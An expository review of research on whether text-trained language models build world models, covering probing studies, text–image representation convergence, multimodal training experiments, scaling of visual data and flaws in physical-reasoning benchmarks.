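Mislabeling mattered in the best-known probing experiment, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs change to that player's color, so one move can change squares some distance from the new disc. Li's team trained a model to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model, which was based on GPT-2, was never given a board or the rules. The moves it predicted were still reliably legal.

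Linear probes recovered the board poorly from the model's activity, but a more flexible, nonlinear probe recovered it with high accuracy. Li's team then edited the activity to represent a different board. In at least some situations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, so the model was using this information to predict moves.

A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Li's team had labeled each disc black or white, but the model, which predicts both players' moves, represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The same pattern of activity therefore means black on one turn and white on the next. Linear probes worked with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and simple vector arithmetic on the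 activity could control the model's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used a probe that turns 512 numbers into three scores for each square, and found that it worked even on a model with a single layer.

These early experiments have held up. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the claim on several kinds of model, using a technique developed to match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. In some cases, the technique matched every model's representations to the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without any examples that paired the two. Spiegel's objection that words can't capture a physical scene as completely as they can a game still applies.

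### Directions, colors and places

Other early work tested models trained on ordinary writing. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few labeled examples of small worlds written out as text, such as a grid with one marked cell and the word "left", or a color's numerical code and its name, then asked it to label new examples. It often could, even when they rotated the grids so that memorized links between words and positions wouldn't help. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), Wang, Isola and Cheung cite this as evidence that text-only models can generalize concepts such as spatial directions. They also cite a 2021 finding that language models arrange color words in a way that resembles how people perceive the colors.

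In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of people, artworks and news events from the activations of Llama 2 models. The models could have learned the locations without seeing a list of coordinates. People mention Lyon and Grenoble together more often than Lyon and Lima, and millions of sentences that mention places together contain a good deal of information about geography.

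These results show that text conveys, at least roughly, where things are and how colors relate. They provide little evidence about whether models can predict what happens next in a physical scene, because facts such as the location of Lyon don't change. Since 2024, much of the research has moved from looking for single facts to comparing whole sets of representations, including those of models trained on different kinds of data.

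### Comparing text models with image models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. A photograph of a cat and a sentence about it are both partial records of the same cat. The paper argues that as models grow and train on more tasks, fewer ways of representing the data will work for all the tasks, so text and image models should become more alike. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that text and image models align because they are "both shadows of the same world" (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*).

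The strong form of this hypothesis would count heavily against the text-alone claim, since a large enough text model would end up with the same representation as a model that had learned from images. Testing it takes some care, because the lists of numbers in two models have different lengths and nothing in one corresponds directly to anything in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbors. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the 10 others that the image model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the 10 most similar captions according to the language model, and counted how many of the same items appeared in both groups:

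overlap = shared neighbors / 10, averaged over all the pictures

Two unrelated models would score just under 0.01 for neighbor overlap on 1,024 captioned pictures. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of image models. Language models with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

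The overlap was modest, though. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 for one typical pair of models on the same 1,024 items, meaning that about 1.35 of every 10 neighbors matched on average.

### How much of the similarity is real

Some measures of similarity increase with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. Longer lists of numbers produce more chance agreement when the sample is small. Deeper models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and took a threshold that chance would rarely exceed:

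corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. When this was applied to 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the items, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. Better language models therefore match image models more closely on which things are neighbors, but there is little sign that they match more closely on the overall arrangement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that untrained models, with random weights, scored higher on a measure of overall similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

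Koepke and colleagues showed that neighbor overlap depends on the size of the collection searched. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models, or pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the image model can find a car seen from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers defined each neighborhood as 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed the same as the collection grew. So image and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

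Short captions could explain this, since a caption that doesn't mention the angle can't help a language model sort cars by angle. Koepke and colleagues tested this with computer-written captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between language and image models rose with caption length at first, then leveled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that uses the distances between all pairs of items, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between image models. This is evidence that caption length isn't the only reason detail is missing, but it isn't conclusive, because even a long caption includes only the details its writer selected.

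They also tested 55 language models and found that newer ones no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered much of the trend by using better captions, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* With detailed descriptions written by people, the correlation between overlap and scores on a broad knowledge test was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so accuracy and relevance seem to matter more than length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores in mathematics, where knowing what things look like is of little use.

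Herbst and colleagues measured overlaps above 0.3 between the best text and image models, compared with about 0.5 between models trained on the same kind of data. About 100 of the thousands of dimensions in each representation captured nearly all of the shared part. But they used 1,024 items and 10 neighbors, so their result is evidence that the models agree on broad categories, not evidence against the finding about fine detail.

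Researchers still disagree about whether the remaining differences will disappear. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the differences come from the data and will persist at any scale. They found that no linear mapping could align existing text and image representations, and that multimodal models built on better-aligned parts made fewer mistakes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found that language and image models approximately match after a rotation when compared by how their representations affect their output. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) warns that the quirks of individual captions distort all such comparisons, and that correcting for them changes which models rank highest.

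In the example of the stack of plates, these results suggest that a text-only model represents reasonably well what plates are and what they resemble. The results give less reason to think that it represents the difference between a stack that leans slightly and one that leans too far.

### Telling a model to see or hear

Most of these comparisons use the activity a caption produces when the model only reads it. Wang and colleagues had the model write about the caption first. They prompted the Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text, to imagine either seeing or hearing what a caption described. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, wrote 128 tokens for each caption, and they averaged its activity over that writing. They then compared each caption's neighbors in this averaged activity with those from a model trained only on images and one trained only on sounds.

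The cue to see increased the text model's overlap with the image model and reduced its overlap with the sound model, while the cue to hear did the opposite. Even without a cue, the overlap was higher when the model wrote a continuation than when it only read the caption. The cues didn't help when the model only read, so their effect depends on what it writes.

Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbors included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural center in South Korea. When cued to see, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the neighbors were other foods. The caption contained none of these details, so the model must have learned them from its training text.

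The effect depends on sensory language that suits the particular scene. Adding 10 random visual words to each caption reduced the overlap, and so did removing the sensory language from the model's text.

The practical benefit was small. Another Qwen3 model, given only captions, answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%. Still, the experiment shows that measurements taken while a model only reads can underestimate what it knows about how things look.

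### Smell, touch and movement

Some sensory knowledge is harder to bring out. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models rate about 4,400 words. Some ratings were of general features, such as how exciting or concrete a word is. Others were of how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, raters judged how much they experience a flower by smelling it.

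People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers used how closely one person's ratings match another's as the standard. The table shows the number of features on which there was no good evidence that a model resembled people less than they resembled each other. The training descriptions come from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Trained on | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
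|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both text-only models failed on every sense and every kind of action. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision. The strength of that relation explained 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% for Google's two models.

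The table doesn't establish that images made the difference. Gemini had also trained on images, and it didn't meet the standard for any sense. GPT-4 also improved on taste, which has almost no relation to vision in people's ratings. GPT-3.5's similarity to people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the similarity between people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Photographs can't supply flavors, so some of the improvement probably came from other differences between the models.

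In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount of written data can correct much of the shortfall. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words. The correlation between the model's and people's arrangements of the test words rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings also raised it, to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for actions improved from 0.105 to 0.345.

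A few thousand ratings can teach a model what the scale means, but not how something named by a word outside the set smells or feels. The model probably already had much of that knowledge and was using it badly. GPT-4o-mini can also process images, so the knowledge didn't necessarily come from text. The improvement was narrow, since fine-tuning on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form hardly improved the ratings.

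Rating a word is a weak test of physical reasoning, because someone could misjudge how much other people use their feet when they experience "ladder" and still know when a ladder will slip.

### Good routes from a bad map

A model can also predict almost perfectly and still have a poor representation of the world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, without a map. Given a start and a destination, the models nearly always produced a route a driver could follow. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions. It contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. When the researchers forced the models to take detours, the models often failed to find a valid route to the destination.

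A model can give good directions on ordinary routes without having a correct map. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are going to the same place. Both can continue in the same ways, so a model with a correct map would treat the two rides alike. Vafa's models often didn't. They had learned which turns tend to follow which, and their directions stopped working when a detour led off the usual routes.

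The directions contained enough information to work out the streets, so a shortage of sensory data doesn't explain the failure. Variety in the data may matter more. The same team found that Othello models trained on random games formed more accurate representations than those trained on championship games. Random games include bad moves, so they cover positions that experts avoid.

The team's 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a model that accurately predicted the future positions of simulated planets orbiting stars. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to give the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravity determines from the masses and the distance. The formula that best fitted the model's answers was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seems to have learned shortcuts for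 predicting orbits instead of Newton's law.

These experiments weaken Sutskever's argument that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. They don't show that large language models fail in the same way, because those models train on far more varied data, including textbooks that state Newton's law. A model could still recite the law but rely on shortcuts when predicting whether a ladder will slip.

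### Having information and using it

Models do best when a question asks for a specific fact or feature, and much worse when they have to apply what they know without such a prompt or in unfamiliar conditions. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) measured part of this difference in 21 models. When the models were asked to rate words on 14 features, including color, touch and emotion, the best model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with people's, close to the 0.87 expected between separate groups of people. Larger models did better on this task. But when the models were asked to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", no model's answers correlated above 0.38 with people's, and larger models did no better. People mentioned feelings more often, while the models mostly gave associated words.

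Chlapanis and colleagues also analyzed two of Google's Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many separate features that are easier to interpret. For most kinds of rating, including the sensory ones where the models' own ratings were poor, they found a feature that correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. This shows that a model's activity can contain information that its answers don't reflect, but not that the information came from text alone, because these Gemma models can also process images.

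Models could also score well in rating studies by memorizing the human ratings, which researchers have published online. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) argue against this in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*. They invited models to give ratings with decimal places, like the published averages, but the models mostly answered in whole or half numbers. Only the average over 10 attempts came close to people's ratings. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 also matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, though this was on general features such as concreteness, not on the senses.

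With better probes, researchers have therefore mostly found more information in the models, and larger models report that information better. Models still fall short on fine visual detail and on applying the information unprompted. No one has yet run an equivalent of the taxi and orbit experiments on a large model known to have been trained only on text.

Size may also matter less than the training objective. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained a text model with joint-embedding prediction, the method LeCun favors, on the text that accompanied 940 million web images. The model had 109 million parameters, and its overlap with image models was 0.184. The best next-token predictor in the comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.154 with about 660 times as many parameters and over 100 times as much text. The smaller model was trained without images,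 so more about the visible world can be learned from text than next-token predictors usually learn. However, text that accompanies images probably describes them more often than ordinary writing does, so the choice of text may explain part of the smaller model's lead.

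## Training experiments that add images and video to text

Developers hope that training a model on pictures will also improve its reasoning about questions that contain no picture, an effect called cross-modal transfer. alexiglad wrote in an essay that this transfer "has not been observed at all", and that adding vision to a language model often makes its reasoning about text worse. He blames captions, which reduce a picture to a few words. "A dog playing in a park" leaves out the breed, the pose, the light and where everything is. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the harm is avoidable, and a few also found a small improvement in reasoning about text.

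### What a fair comparison holds equal

Most multimodal models begin as language models already trained on text. Developers attach a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, and train the combined model on pictures paired with text. Its success at a task could therefore come from either the text or the pictures, and failure may mean only that the new training overwrote what the model had learned from text.

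This overwriting can be severe. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, ordinary training on image-text examples. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, fell from 73.4% to 49.9%. Every training example included an image, so the model got no practice with text-only problems.

Training from random weights avoids both difficulties, but researchers still have to decide what to hold equal. The cost of a training run is roughly

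arithmetic operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that process each token and D is the number of tokens. At equal cost, every image token takes the place of a text token, so the multimodal model reads less. At equal text, the multimodal run costs more. A comparison at equal text shows whether pictures add anything to what a model learns from its reading. A comparison at equal cost shows whether they are worth the text they displace.

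### Half a trillion tokens of video

In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, including LeCun, reported the largest set of such experiments. Their standard model used 1.5 billion parameters for each token. They trained one copy on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data, which doubled the computation to about 9 × 10²¹ operations. The models learned text by predicting the next token. For pictures and video frames, the researchers added random noise and trained the models to remove it.

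Adding video left text perplexity almost unchanged. Compared with the text-only model, perplexity was slightly lower on new pages from the same web collection and slightly higher on a private collection of notes that resembled the training text less. Adding captioned pictures from the web raised perplexity more. Tong and colleagues suspect the captions were the cause, because perplexity rose more when the captions differed more from ordinary web text. If they are right, the BabyLM entrants who replaced stories with captions may have had the same problem.

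The researchers also compared the two kinds of training using different amounts of computation. At 10²¹ operations, the standard multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model (lower is better). In a different design, the text-only model did better, with 12.0 compared with 12.3. Differences this small, in opposite directions, suggest that visual data neither helps nor hurts text prediction much.

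The standard model's design may have contributed to this. Text and visual tokens shared its attention layers, which combine information from different positions, but went through separate versions of the layers that hold about half of the parameters. Separating these layers improved both perplexity and picture quality, but it may also have limited how much text processing could gain from video.

At 256 tokens per frame and one frame a second, 520 billion tokens come to about 560,000 hours of video, or 35 times what LeCun's four-year-old has seen. Video could still teach a language model about the world without noticeably lowering its perplexity, because perplexity is an average over all text, and little of that text depends on physical knowledge. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on how objects behave, and video doubled the probability the model gives to the right word in those cases,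 from 0.4 to 0.8. The average loss would fall by 0.0007, and a perplexity of 13.30 would become 13.29. An improvement that small would almost certainly go undetected in an experiment of this kind.

The frame rate is another reason for caution. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so at one frame a second the whole fall can happen between two frames. The training data therefore included frames of glasses on tables and of glass on floors, but seldom frames of the fall itself.

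The choice of vision encoder is less of a concern for this result. The default encoder, SigLIP 2, learned from pictures paired with text, so its output already reflects how people describe things. But when Tong and colleagues repeated the comparison with encoders trained on pictures alone and with raw pixels, text perplexity was about the same each time, and raw pixels did slightly better than the encoders. The choice matters more for the tests of visual ability, where SigLIP 2 gave the best results. Model size matters for all their findings, since 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by commercial standards and larger models might use video differently.

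### What text contributes to vision

Text helped picture generation more than pictures helped text prediction. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and the same amounts of captioned pictures. Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text barely changed text perplexity, while adding text to a fixed amount of picture data consistently improved the pictures the model generated. The researchers think text probably helped because the picture-generation tests start from a written description, so a model that understands descriptions better has an advantage.

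*Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) did not find this benefit. It compared an image generator that started from Qwen3-0.6B, which had already trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, with one that started from random weights, and both produced pictures of similar quality. The text came before the pictures in this experiment, while Tong and colleagues mixed text and pictures throughout training. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the disagreement.

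*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied what text alone can contribute to understanding pictures. The researchers trained more than 100 language models on text from scratch, then attached a vision encoder to each and trained it briefly on captioned pictures and visual questions. In most comparisons the visual training was the same, so differences in visual ability had to come from the text.

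Sixteen of these models, with 3 billion parameters each, were each trained on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source. On tests of counting, depth and spatial layout, the best models were those trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, and those trained on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. Han and colleagues then varied the mixture. Visual scores kept improving until text that involves reasoning made up about 75% of it. A little text about how things look was essential, but adding more soon stopped helping.

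Recognizing what a picture shows, or reading the words in it, depended more on the encoder and the visual training. Among the text sources, only a broad sample of web pages clearly helped with these abilities. So text seems to teach a model how to reason about a scene, while the encoder and the pictures do more to teach it what is in the scene. Code contains very little knowledge about plates or kitchens, so it probably helped by teaching the models to follow rules and keep track of several things at once.

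The mixture had modest effects. Average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures tried in the search for the best one, and each was trained only once. In a larger test, with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a mixture with more reasoning text scored 38.6%, compared with 37.3% for a mixture chosen for language tasks. Han and colleagues also asked the smaller models to explain their answers. Training on code in place of all the other text raised the share of sound explanations from 4.5% to only 9.5%. They also warn that models can guess the answer to a visual question from its wording, without using the picture.

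### General data and special skills

Tong and colleagues also tested how much a visual skill depends on practice at that exact skill. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. Each of the others got 20 billion tokens of these questions and 80 billion of either video, captioned pictures or plain text. All the mixed models answered questions about pictures better than the model trained only on questions, even the one whose extra data was plain text. But collections of visual questions are fairly small, so the question-only model probably saw the same examples many times, which would have reduced what it could learn.

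A navigation test gave a similar result. The model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, such as how far to go forward and how much to turn, and generated the next view. To plan a route, a program used the model to predict the results of 120 sequences of movements and selected those whose final view looked most like a picture of the goal. Models trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of other data planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Of the other kinds of data, ordinary video helped most, but text also helped.

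The researchers also fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance levelled off at about 1%. That is still 2 billion tokens, enough for about 1.5 million examples of five frames each, so the model still trained on a lot of navigation data. But the experiment does show that general data can replace most of the navigation data, which is useful for a robotics company with few recordings from its own robots.

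It is also the best evidence in these experiments that video teaches something about how the world changes. The model learned to predict what a camera would see after moving through a mostly still scene, which is the kind of prediction LeCun wants from a world model. Predicting what a stack of plates will do is harder, because the outcome depends on weight and friction, which a camera does not record.

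### How much visual data a larger model needs

A developer with more computing power can spend it on a larger model, on more data or on both. To find the best division, researchers fix a budget and train several models that all cost the same, from small ones with a lot of data to large ones with little. Loss plotted against model size makes a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget. Repeating this at several budgets shows how the best size N and the best amount of data D grow with computing power C. For Tong and colleagues' standard models, the results were:

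text: N grows as C^0.47, D grows as C^0.53

vision: N grows as C^0.37, D grows as C^0.63

A larger budget should be split almost equally between a larger model and more data when training on text, but more of it should go into data when training on vision. This agrees with the finding that networks learn less structure from an image token than from a text token.

At equal budgets, the ratio of visual to text data grows only as C^0.10, so it doubles when the budget grows a thousandfold. But a multimodal model has to use one network for both, and its size can't suit text and vision at once. Dividing the exponents gives the best amount of data for a model of a given size:

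text: D grows as N^(0.53 / 0.47) = N^1.13

vision: D grows as N^(0.63 / 0.37) = N^1.70

The ratio between them therefore grows as N^0.57. The table shows how much more data a larger model needs than one with a billion parameters.

| Parameters | Text needed | Visual data needed | Rise in the ratio of visual data to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 13 times as much | 50 times as much | 3.7-fold |
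| 100 billion | 180 times as much | 2,500 times as much | 14-fold |
| 1 trillion | 2,450 times as much | 126,000 times as much | 51-fold |

If a developer trained a trillion-parameter model on the right amount of text and kept the old ratio of visual data to text, the model would get about a fiftieth of the visual data it could use. Supplying the rest would take more computing power and data than developers now use to pretrain language models.

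A mixture-of-experts design reduces the mismatch. In the standard design, every text token uses all the parameters available for text. In a mixture of experts, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Tong and colleagues increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 while using 16 at a time. Total parameters rose from 2.3 billion to 51 billion, but the computation per token hardly changed, and both text prediction and pictures improved. In a model with 256 experts, they found that far more experts were used mainly for text than mainly for pictures, a split that developed during training without the researchers specifying it.

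With this design, the best amount of data grew as C^0.59 for text and C^0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the ratio of visual data to text would rise about 5-fold by 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold by a trillion, instead of 14-fold and 51-fold. The ratio rises less almost entirely because the exponent for text increased, which means the model can use more text. This makes training more balanced, but it doesn't help a developer who is running out of text.

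The 51-fold figure is a rough extrapolation. If the exponent for visual data were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the rise at a trillion parameters would be 13-fold. Tong and colleagues compared models at up to about 10²¹ operations, while a trillion-parameter model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take over 100,000 times as many. They also measured vision by how well a model removes noise from pictures. Understanding a picture may need less data than drawing one, because much of the detail doesn't matter.

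### Questions about the senses

Researchers can also look for a benefit by comparing finished models with and without vision. This is less controlled than training from scratch, but the models are larger. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sight, sound, texture, taste or smell. One is whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. Another is which of four fruits has the roughest skin.

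People scored 86.0%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%, and Qwen-Max, a text-only model from Alibaba, scored 68.7%. Alibaba's comparable model with vision, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 64.7%. The table compares four text-only models with multimodal models built on them.

| Text-only model | Score | Model with vision | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% | 3.4 |
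| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% | 1.6 |

The models with vision did better in all four pairs, but only by 2.3 points on average. They had also received other extra training, which may account for some of the gain. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen2's score by about 13 points, far more than adding vision did.

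Qwen-Max had never heard, touched, tasted or smelled anything, but it scored 87.9% on questions about sounds, textures, tastes and smells, almost the same as people (88.0%). On visual questions it scored 61.1%, compared with 85.2% for people. If a lack of sensory data were the main problem, the models should have done worst on touch, taste and smell, because their training included no sensory data of those kinds.

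The hardest questions involved mentally moving or changing a shape, such as rotating a numeral or folding a rectangle. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were bad at spatial reasoning in general, rather than just lacking particular facts. Text seems to be a good source for comparisons people often make, such as which food is bitter, but a poor one for steps people carry out in their heads without describing them.

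Training on more questions of the same kind raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 58.2% to 79.3%, though the model remained well behind people on the spatial questions. It may have learned what these particular questions require more than how to imagine a rotation. The same training did not significantly improve Qwen2 models. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison within pairs is more relevant today because it doesn't depend on how good the models were overall.

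### Pictures that improved reasoning about text

*More Than Seeing*, published in October 2026 by Wu, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, reports the best-controlled comparison yet. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on the same 250 billion tokens from text sources and 75 billion tokens from captioned pictures and illustrated pages. One model in each pair received the pictures. For the other, the researchers replaced every piece of every picture with an identical blank. They trained both models on the same words in the same order, including the captions, with the same amount of compute. Neither model used a pretrained encoder, which could have brought in knowledge from elsewhere.

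Training with pictures barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text. The loss differed by at most 0.13%, and average scores on 15 general language tests were also close. Wu and colleagues also gave the models 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning. In the largest pair, with 3 billion active parameters, the model trained with pictures scored 44.3% and the other 39.9%. This gain didn't show up in perplexity, so the flat perplexity in Tong and colleagues' experiments doesn't rule out a similar benefit from video.

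The advantage varied across the six model sizes. It was 3.6 points for models with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points at two larger sizes, and absent at one size. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this variation is probably chance. Size again had a much larger effect. Without any pictures, going from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters raised the score from 15.1% to 39.9%.

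During the training of the largest pair of models, pictures helped most consistently with finding objects in a described scene, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. In the block problems, separate blocks sit on a table and the model must give a sequence of moves that builds a particular tower. The model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of these problems, and the model trained without them solved 21.0%. On one problem that required a ten-block tower, the model trained with pictures succeeded in all four attempts, getting all 18 moves right in the first. The other model failed all four times, and in its first attempt it stopped after six legal moves with most of the tower unbuilt.

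But the model with pictures also made more impossible moves. It broke a rule in about 45% of its attempts at block problems, often by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it, compared with 22% for the model without pictures. This may be partly because the model without pictures gave up too early more often, which left it fewer chances to break a rule. Still, pictures seem to have helped the model keep track of the goal more than they taught it which blocks can be picked up.

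Among the 15 tests, the one closest to the stack of plates measures everyday physical common sense by asking how to use objects and what will support what. Pictures made little difference on this test, on average over the course of training. Both models improved greatly on it with size, so text appears to teach a good deal of this knowledge. But the pictures were still images, which can't show what happens when someone pulls a plate out.

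The experiment contradicts alexiglad's claim that vision never improves reasoning about text and gives some support to Hinton's view that seeing makes learning easier. But the model without pictures was trained partly on blanks, where a real developer would have used more text. The comparison shows that pictures help more than blanks, but not whether they help more than the same amount of extra text.

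Pictures can also help for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of the world. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model learned to retrieve information about objects described in text, from examples with at most eight objects. It relied almost entirely on the position of each item, a shortcut that often failed under conditions it hadn't trained on. Further training that included pictures raised its accuracy under those conditions from 37.2% to 69.5%, with no pictures in the test. The model had learned a more reliable way to keep track of the objects without needing to learn anything about them, and it might have learned the same thing from suitably varied text.

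*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compared existing models trained further on images of pages from scientific documents with models trained further on text that software had extracted from those pages. The models trained on the images did better on text-only tests of scientific reasoning. The paper attributes this to extraction, which loses or weakens information that reasoning needs. By that explanation, the images helped because they preserved the documents' content better, so the result doesn't bear on whether a model needs images of the physical world.

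The evidence that raw video improves reasoning is weak. After measuring the damage from ordinary image training, Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 7 million silent, uncaptioned clips before the image training. The model learned to predict an encoder's representation of the next piece of a frame, an objective close to joint-embedding prediction. After the same image training, it averaged 48.9% on 14 text tests, compared with 48.0% without the clips. It gained 5.5 points on a set of difficult reasoning problems, but two runs of the image training from the same starting point had differed by 11.7 points. On physical common sense it scored 72.2%, compared with 72.3% without the clips. The clips contained one frame every five seconds, so they showed even less motion than the video Tong and colleagues used.

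## Tests of physical and social reasoning

The models in those training experiments were small, and their scores often differed by only a few points. Commercial models are far more capable, and researchers can compare them directly with people. Nearly all the leading ones were also trained on images, so their failures bear mainly on the text-images-and-code claim. A high score on a visual test doesn't always mean that the model used the visual input.

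### Answering without the picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six widely used visual tests without the pictures and videos, and didn't tell them anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures and videos. In a separate experiment, when asked about images that didn't exist, leading models confidently described them more than 60% of the time, sometimes including a license plate number.

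Some of this accuracy comes from general knowledge and some from flaws in the tests. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it never saw an X-ray, it must have relied on which diagnoses are common and on patterns in how people wrote the questions and answers. Telling a model the name of a test also raised its score, which suggests that some questions had leaked into its training data.

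VSI-Bench, a popular test of spatial reasoning about rooms, had a simpler flaw. *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt the test, found that "2" was the correct answer to 53% of the original counting questions. A program that always answered "2" would have scored 62% on these questions, ahead of GPT-5.2 (57%) and Gemini 3 Pro (45%).

Score gains during training can be misleading in the same way. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that training a model on physics problems with diagrams could raise its score even when the training images contained no valid visual information. A model's score on a visual test can therefore rise without the model getting better at interpreting images.

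Tests also become outdated as models improve. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which was meant to stay hard for much longer. Once models get nearly everything right, researchers write a new test, so the tests in use tend to be ones that models still fail. Some are designed to be hard for models. A large gap on such a test shows that a weakness exists, but it probably exaggerates how often the weakness would matter in ordinary life.

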